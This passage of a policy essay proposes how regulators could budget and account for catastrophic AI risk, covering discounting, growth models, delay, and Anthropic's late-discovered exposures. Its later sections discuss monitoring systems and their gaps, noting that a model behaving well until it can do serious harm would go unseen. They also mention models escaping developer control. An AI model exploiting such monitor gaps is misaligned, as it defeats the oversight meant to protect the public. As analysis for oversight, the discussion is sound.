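Discounting the future means counting a benefit or harm for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with an otherwise endless future, a 1% risk of catastrophe today is equivalent to losing 0.33 years of present life, while the same risk nine years from now is equivalent to losing 0.25. Discounting therefore appears to favour taking the risk late, because the years people enjoy beforehand count the most.

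But delaying a launch also delays its benefits, and discounting reduces their value too. In Bostrom's model, whether discounting favours launching earlier or later depends on how much better life would be after the launch. In this example, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now, but longer | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
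| Twice as good, and longer | Wait 6 months | Launch now |

In the first row, an impatient person cares less about the distant centuries that a launch would add, and more about surviving the next few years. In the second, the same person also wants the better life to begin soon. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that time preference discounts both the future risk of extinction and the future gains from AI.

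The good reasons for discounting money don't show that a death in 2126 matters less than a death in 2026. People can invest money, their successors may be richer, and a promised benefit may not arrive. Bostrom accounts separately for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, so his 3% discount rate measures only impatience. Individuals may be impatient about their own lives, but it is hard to see why that entitles them to discount other people's.

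A regulator shouldn't discount the probabilities in a risk budget, whatever rate it uses for benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1% chance of catastrophe a century from now would count as about 0.05%. A developer could then fit about 20 such risks into a 1% ceiling by arranging for the harm to come late.

### Whether progress itself brings safety

Economists have built models in which faster technological progress lowers the total risk to humanity, even if it raises the risk for a while. In the simplest version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A. The total is then

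cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

which adds up the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. (They use the sum of hazards as their measure, which is close to the probability when the total is small.) If a dangerous stage lasts 50 years at 0.1% a year, it contributes about 5%. Going through it twice as fast contributes about 2.5%. Stopping halfway leaves people exposed to the 0.1% forever, so a catastrophe becomes certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a world that keeps returning to 1924. It would escape today's dangers, but would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again and again.

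That version works only if technology eventually becomes safe. The second model explains why it might. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the value of extra consumption falls too slowly as people grow richer, spending on safety never catches up with the risk, and indefinite survival becomes impossible.

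These results apply to a balanced acceleration, which brings forward protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the conclusion can reverse if some safeguards don't arrive any sooner. A faster AI race may be unbalanced in this way, since laws and international agreements don't speed up with the models.

Their argument is also about the danger of having a technology, and much of the risk from AI may come from the step of developing it. Let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time that the same steps take, and changes their total risk by a factor of 2^(ζ−1):

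| Power (ζ) | Hazard rate at double speed | Total risk of the same steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubles |

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could exceed 1 if developers who hurry have less time to learn from one model before building the next. Policy can also change the result, because a single safety measure, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, protects against several experiments run at the same time. The abstract of the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate can be finite if faster experimentation makes each step riskier.

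Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, this amounts to setting ζ at 1, so total risk depends on where development stops, not on how fast it proceeds. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of consumption brings the same gain in wellbeing, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a 33% risk of extinction. If the gains shrink faster (a coefficient of 2 in the standard utility formula), it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a 4.4% risk.

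A small change in how much people value extra wealth changes the acceptable risk more than sevenfold. The calculations are also delicate in other ways. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, but a 2025 update reported a coding error. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

The case for speed relies on the hope that the dangerous period will end, and Thorstad challenges that hope. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote his complaint that people have mostly asserted that the period will end without a strong defence, but they consider their present model robust to his criticism of an earlier draft. In *High risk, low reward*, which Harris (2023) summarises, Thorstad argues that if every century carries the same risk, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of life, because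 the next century is just as dangerous.

His doubt especially weakens the case for taking risk early. In the example of a 0.4% deployment risk, the reward for acting early was the end of background risk, which disappears if there is no safe era to reach. A reply to the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* gives one reason why wealth might not bring safety. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The Kuznets curve coherently explains how the danger could pass, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

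### What an extra year would buy

In his essays of September and November 2026, Amodei applies the case for delay to the present. He wants to slow down because AI has advanced much faster since the summer, now that it helps to build its successors, and because the OpenAI incident convinced him that developers don't control their systems well enough. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use the time to improve alignment. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempting global coordination.

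The most important number is how much safety a month of research produces, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on it. Gan models the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of losing control, with both figures taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the matching calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), half of that risk comes from running the models (state risk) and half from the steps between them (step risk). Slower development by itself adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so delay helps only through the safety research done in the meantime.

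Gan prefers that the developer put all its computing power into safety first, then develop at the original pace. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to do the research that would have taken half of them a year earlier, and it can use the rest for more safety work. This version of the plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

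That is a large gain, although 8% is still eight times a 1% ceiling. The gain also depends on safety research being productive enough. To keep the final model within the monthly risk limit, safety knowledge must cut its hazard by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the work takes at least 17 months. The developer has 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

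The calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock* puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three of the 18 months. An early pause can still be useful, because knowledge gained then protects every later model. On the paper's figures, one year of safety research cuts the hazard at all later stages by 64%, which would reduce a 75% risk to about 39%, before adding any risk from the year itself. But a pause that begins after the most dangerous steps can't remove the risk already taken.

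The measures Amodei has proposed so far would gain much less time than the year or two he wants. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model assists research would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

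Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that a careful company should not stop alone if it has about an 80% chance of success when hurrying and its rivals have only 60%.

The same numbers leave room for a shorter delay. Suppose a year's wait would cut the careful company's risk from 20% to 10%, but might let a rival with a 40% risk get there first. With a chance q of losing the lead, the total risk is

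10% × (1 − q) + 40% × q

which is below 20% as long as q is less than one in three. A company with a two-year lead should therefore wait, while a company whose rivals are a month behind may only hand the launch to somebody else. Under a common limit, q falls to zero because everyone waits.

### Who bears an early or a late risk

Most people exposed at the start of a ten-year budget will still be alive at its end, so the main conflict is between people who can wait and people who can't. Suppose the launch risk halves each year. Under Bostrom's formula, someone with a 20% chance of dying in any given year would gain from a launch at any risk up to 22%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk falls to about 2%.

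Bostrom argues that policymakers who give priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left. Someone who gives priority to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan would favour a later one. Bostrom rejects the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little, and cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. He makes a good case that old people's lives matter as much as anyone's, but it doesn't follow that young people must accept a 22% risk for their sake.

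The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient chooses the operation and is the only one who dies if it fails, whereas a launch puts everyone at risk, including those who refused. Defenders of an early launch can answer that nobody asked the dying whether they would accept a delay, and that a regulator who blocks a cure shares responsibility for the deaths it would have prevented. That answer has force when the cure exists and the risk to others is small, but much less when the cure is only hoped for and the risk falls on eight billion people, because they have a stronger claim against being killed than anyone has to a gamble that might save them. Delay also allows for something closer to consent. It gives the public time to deliberate, which Amodei cites as one reason for pacing, and after ten years today's eight-year-olds would be old enough to vote.

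Bostrom observes that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet born, and relatively little even to living people in other countries. This observation doesn't justify their behaviour. A risk of extinction in the first year threatens everyone who would have lived later, whether or not they would have shared in the benefits.

Back-loading seems to treat successors worse, because it leaves them more of the permitted risk. One defence is that they will be richer. That is a reason to leave them more of the cost of safety, but it doesn't make their deaths less bad. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, and the models of growth and risk imply that richer people would pay more. Another defence is that successors will be better protected, which is a sound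 reason to wait, but an assessor must count it only once. If better methods have already reduced the estimate for a later release from 0.4% to 0.1%, the regulator can't cite better protection again to treat that 0.1% as less serious.

The present generation can also spend more on safety, which lowers the risk for both groups. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when giving no weight to future generations. A government that delays a release without paying for safety research leaves its successors nearly the same danger and makes people who need treatment now wait longer for it.

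### Whether later restraint is credible

Under a front-loaded plan, people accept more danger now in return for a promise of caution later. Suppose one regulator controls the first five years and another the last five, and the first can't guarantee that the second will show restraint. Under the front-loaded plan, the first regulator allows 0.75% and leaves 0.25% for the second. The back-loaded plan reverses these amounts. If the second regulator keeps to the budget, the risk adds up to 1% under either plan. If it abandons the budget and allows 0.55% every year, the total reaches 3.5% under the front-loaded plan and 3% under the back-loaded one.

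Restraint may also become harder after an early success. By then a company has customers, investors and staff who depend on the next release, and the lack of accidents so far makes the danger look smaller. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise may be sincere, but he has given no probability at which the company would stop, so outsiders can't tell when the promise would apply. Lotz notes that Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

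A back-loaded plan also relies on a promise that the benefits will eventually come. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end, even though nobody decided to make it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the people deciding may always be fairly young and healthy, and for them another decade of safety research is worth having. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single international body with wide discretion might have no competitors.

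He also lists ways a pause can increase the later risk. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, development may leap ahead when it ends. If a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse the next one, when it would do more good. A national ban may move the work abroad or into military programmes.

Both kinds of promise are easier to believe when whoever makes them gives something up first. A developer that wants to take more risk next year can show this year that it stops when a test fails. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. A regulator can likewise tie the later share of a budget to evidence, so that the launch goes ahead only once independent assessors put its risk below a stated figure. The American proposal on radiation doses also requires restraint first, since it lets workers use dose they have saved but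 not borrow from future years.

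## Keeping the account: carry-over, overspending and error

A promise to take less risk later is easier to check if someone keeps an account of the risk taken so far. There is little published guidance on how to do this for AI. The survey of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues leaves out recording, monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

### What goes into the account

Suppose a regulator with a 1% ceiling over ten years keeps 0.1% in reserve for errors and gives five developers 0.18% each. One developer's first model has an allowance of 0.05%, made up of 0.02% for launch and 0.015% for each of two years in service. The regulator should set aside the whole 0.05% when it approves the release. If it deducted only the launch risk, the developer could launch nine models and have none of its budget left to cover the risk of running them.

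| Event | Risk already run | Set aside for approved use | Free balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0.18% |
| Regulator approves model A | 0% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Developer launches model A | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Developer withdraws A after one year | 0.035% | 0% | 0.145% |
| Regulator approves model B | 0.035% | 0.05% | 0.095% |
| Developer finds that A's monitor had been off, adding 0.01% | 0.045% | 0.05% | 0.085% |

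Committed risk, such as the risk from published model weights, goes straight into the first column. Planned exposures should be entered in the account before they happen, and unplanned ones as soon as anyone notices them.

The developer should supply the records of use, and someone else should turn them into a probability. Anthropic's current arrangements fall short of this. Under Anthropic's policy, its own experts draft each Risk Report, and a yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Outside review of a report's substance is required only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The trust had not asked for a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

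A useful check requires access to more than the public text. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators saw five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August report with internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced criticisms that the company called fair. This is a quick way to find omissions, but the model may share flaws with the models it is assessing, so it can't replace an independent reviewer.

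When the free balance reaches zero, the developer should not make new releases, widen access or start new internal uses. Models already in service can continue on the amount set aside for them, which also has to cover shutting them down safely. The only exception should be actions that lower the total risk. For example, a security patch that carries a 0.001% risk and removes a 0.01% risk should go ahead even if the free balance is zero.

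### May unused budget be carried over?

Suppose an even split would allow the industry 0.1% a year, but it uses only 0.04% in each of the first five years, leaving 0.3% unused. If unused budget expires every year, the industry can use at most 0.7% over the decade. If everything carries over, it can still use the full 1%, but it could also use 0.4% in the sixth year alone.

If unused budget expires each year, a developer with 0.05% left in December has a reason to release a model then, even if it would be safer in March. Carry-over reduces this incentive to rush. But if it allows four times the usual risk in one year, people have less time to discover that the estimates are wrong. Carry-over also turns allowances that nobody would have used into real exposure, as the American proposal on unused radiation dose might.

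A reasonable default is to allow carry-over within the ten years but let no year exceed twice its normal share. The industry could then use 0.2% in each of years six to eight and 0.1% in each of the last two, which brings the total to 1%. A large one-time step would need its own allowance outside the yearly cap. Nobody should be able to borrow from later years, because the total would then stay within 1% only if the industry took less risk in those years, which it may not do.

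Any budget left unspent after ten years should expire. A large leftover suggests that the old ceiling was higher than it needed to be, which is a poor reason to loosen the next one. Expiry isn't needed to limit the total risk for all time, because a ceiling that halves every decade does that with or without carry-over.

### Does survival earn a refund?

After nine years without a catastrophe, in which the industry has used 0.9% of its 1% risk budget, a developer might argue that the past risks are sunk costs. Nothing can change them now, so a sensible decision ignores them. On this argument, only future risk matters, and the industry should have a fresh 1% to use instead of the last 0.1%.

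A regulator should not restore a developer's spent risk budget because no harm followed, even though the past can't be changed. People can ask for this only if they have survived, so a regulator who agreed once on those grounds would have to agree every time. If the budget were restored every year, the industry could run a 1% risk ten times in a decade, for a cumulative risk of 9.6%. If it were restored every month, the cumulative risk would be 70%. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe as people judge it at the start of the decade, so a risk counts whether or not harm follows.

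The sunk-cost argument does show that an empty account isn't always a good reason to refuse something valuable. If a release in year ten offered a far larger benefit than anyone had foreseen, the regulator could openly raise the ceiling and defend the decision on those grounds. Survival until then doesn't strengthen the case, because under a 1% ceiling the regulator was at least 99% confident of it from the start.

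By default, a developer should get back only the risk that nobody ran, even if the risk people did run caused no harm. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of a hidden flaw that, if present, has a 1% chance each day of causing the catastrophe. By day 100, people have run a risk of 0.032%. If the developer withdraws the model then, the other 0.018% can return to the developer's free balance, less any risk that outlasts the withdrawal. If the model stays in service for years without incident, the developer gets nothing back, even though the model is almost certainly sound by then. That record may still justify a lower charge for a successor that shares the model's design.

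### When past exposure cost more than the record shows

A corrected entry should be the estimate a competent assessor would have made with the right facts about the exposure and the best current methods. It can't depend on how things turned out, because in hindsight every risk that did no harm can look like zero.

Suppose a developer records a risk of 0.10% and then discovers that the right figure is 0.16%. One option is to forgive the difference, since cutting future releases won't undo the exposure. But then a developer would gain by underestimating first and correcting later, and the industry's total risk could exceed 1% without anyone having to stop. Deducting the full 0.06% keeps the total accurate, but a developer that expects to lose a release over every error it finds will search less thoroughly.

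The regulator can use its reserve to protect both the total and the developer's incentive to report errors. It records the full correction, but if the developer found and reported the error itself, half is deducted from the reserve. The developer then has 0.05% left, enough for one more release, instead of 0.02%. If an outsider found the error, the full correction is deducted from the developer's budget.

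If the right figure is 0.24%, the developer has overspent its share by 0.06 percentage points. It should stop all new exposures, and the regulator should cover the excess from the reserve or, if that is empty, from other developers' unused shares. This is unfair to the other developers, but otherwise the total would rise. Deducting the same amount from the developer's share in the next decade would discourage overspending.

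Corrections can also lower an estimate. The earlier rule that lower estimates need independent review applies here too, because developers will look harder for errors whose correction would benefit them.

### Two late entries at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report corrected an omission in its February one. According to The Next Web, which quotes the report, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people working for outside vendors had some 133 million exchanges there, and ai.rud.is gives the same dates and figures. The February report came out during that period but "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", which would be a missing entry in a risk account. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low",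 but a regulator can't tell from those ratings how much to deduct from a risk budget.

The missing entry was also hard to reconstruct. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the stored conversations. It ran a model over every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

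An assessor can use that result to estimate how often contractors attempt misuse and whether any harm is still to come, but shouldn't reduce the charge to zero just because nobody succeeded. If this traffic carries a risk of 0.001% a year with the classifiers and 0.01% without them, eleven months without them would add about 0.008%, or nearly 5% of a 0.18% share. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, so its own figure would presumably be lower. But it also says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely, so a regulator has good reason to keep a reserve for undiscovered errors.

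The other late entry is for real-world exposure that an account would have listed as simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that some tests the company had believed to be sealed off had live internet access. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic identified it on 24 July, about three months later.

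It is unclear how many runs should count against the risk budget. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six of them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the larger number to mean that all of those runs had open access, which goes further than Anthropic's wording. The office of US Representative Casar has asked the company what period, models and types of test the figure covers. At a risk of one in a billion per run, six runs would add almost nothing, while 141,006 would add 0.014%. The exposure includes every run with an open connection, whether or not the model used it, so it isn't limited to the six runs with incidents. Until the developer can show which runs had no open connection, the regulator should count all 141,006.

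Both errors arose on systems that outsiders helped to run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An account should therefore start from a list of every system that runs a model, including contractors' and testers' systems. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new precautions in place, which is the right response when nobody can yet measure the exposure.

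### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even with every exposure in the account, the reasoning behind an estimate may be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

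P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed is one in 1,000, and the risk would be 1% if the argument were flawed. The possibility of a flawed argument contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. The possibility of a sound argument adds only about one in a billion. The risk to enter in the account is therefore about one in 100,000, some 10,000 times the calculated figure.

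| Calculated risk | Chance of a flawed argument | Risk if it is flawed | Risk to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.051% |

The second row uses a figure from the debate over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which Ord and his co-authors used as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would produce a disastrous black hole. Lowering the calculated risk to this level hardly changes the result, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance of error. The correction barely matters in the last row, so the problem mainly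 affects very small estimates.

Although no safety argument is certain, this method doesn't make every activity look dangerous, because the result also depends on the third column, the risk if the argument fails. A spreadsheet program is almost certainly harmless even if its safety argument fails, but 1% may be too low for a highly capable model if the argument that it can't escape its developer's control fails. An assessor has to estimate how dangerous the activity would look without the argument, and people will disagree about that for colliders as well as for AI.

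The chance that an argument is flawed is easier to study, because a regulator can count how many past assessments needed serious correction. If one in 20 did, the fourth row applies, and a model with a calculated risk of one in a billion uses one release's entire share of the budget.

This charge applies once per argument, however many exposures rely on it. If one argument covers a billion decisions, a flaw in it is a shared cause of failure, so the regulator should add one in 100,000 once for the whole group.

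A second argument can reduce the charge if it could succeed where the first fails. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, both fail in one case in a million, and the risk falls to about one in 90 million. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also defeat the second, the risk is about one in a million. That is a tenth of the risk of relying on one argument, but about 90 times the risk with independent arguments, so it matters that reviewers don't share the first team's assumptions.

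### Entitlements, moving thresholds and fresh starts

Developers may come to treat their share of the budget as property. One sign is a series of releases all estimated at 0.049% or 0.050% risk, which suggests that developers stop working on safety once they reach the limit, or adjust their estimates to meet it. Another is a rush of releases just before unused budget expires. A regulator can discourage both by charging for each unit of risk, requiring developers already below the limit to reduce risk further where that is cheap, and stating from the start that it may lower shares without compensation.

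Developers may also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, saying this would better track the danger it was concerned about. The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, the company's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. So they might have met the old threshold. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

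Each change may have been sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell a better rule from a more convenient one. Mowshowitz predicts that developers will change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants much stronger justification for changing a threshold that a model is about to cross. A practical default would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, and to publish results under both the old and new thresholds for a year. Changes to the method of estimating risk need the same treatment, because halving every estimate has the same effect as doubling the budget.

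A new policy can also erase the record of risk already used. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. If a developer with a 0.18% share had already used 0.15%, and a new policy gave it another 0.18%, it could run a total risk of 0.33%. An auditor can catch this just by checking that the opening balance under the new policy matches the closing balance under the old one, as it always should.

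A risk account should preserve its superseded estimates so that readers can see which figures changed and when. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former safety goals in this way, with their original wording and dates. One entry shows that the company set a testing goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and completed it on 6 October.

### Can software keep the account?

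CENTRY, a monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju proposed in November 2026, would estimate risk continuously instead of every few months. It would predict how an AI system will behave, compare the prediction with what the system does, and use any discrepancy to infer whether the data, the hardware or the model has become riskier. It could then restrict that component. Besides the combined limit described earlier, the proposal includes a stricter test that requires each component to stay within its own limit, so that low hardware risk can't offset the risk from a dangerous model.

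This could catch a change that a report every three to six months would miss. But CENTRY limits the level of risk at each moment and does not keep a running total. A model that stays just below its limit for ten years passes the same test as one that does so for two, although it uses five times as much of a risk budget. The system also permits a small chance that some component will exceed its limit within each forecast period. If that chance is 1% every 30 days, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is about 71%. Although a breach is not a catastrophe, a regulator would also have to divide the allowance for breaches over the decade.

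The estimates are a bigger problem. CENTRY learns from past cases that link behaviour to its causes, and no past case includes an AI catastrophe. Banerjee and Raju suggest starting with controlled experiments, simulations and incident investigations. These may teach it to recognise ordinary faults, but a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm would show nothing unusual beforehand. The mathematical guarantees also assume that the risk ratings are well calibrated and that the monitor can see every interaction. Neither of Anthropic's late entries would have appeared unless someone had connected the monitor to the contractors' platforms and the test partner's machines.

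CENTRY would therefore be more useful for warning the regulator than for keeping the account. When its estimate rises, the regulator could increase the charge and investigate, but it should not lower the charge just because the estimate falls.
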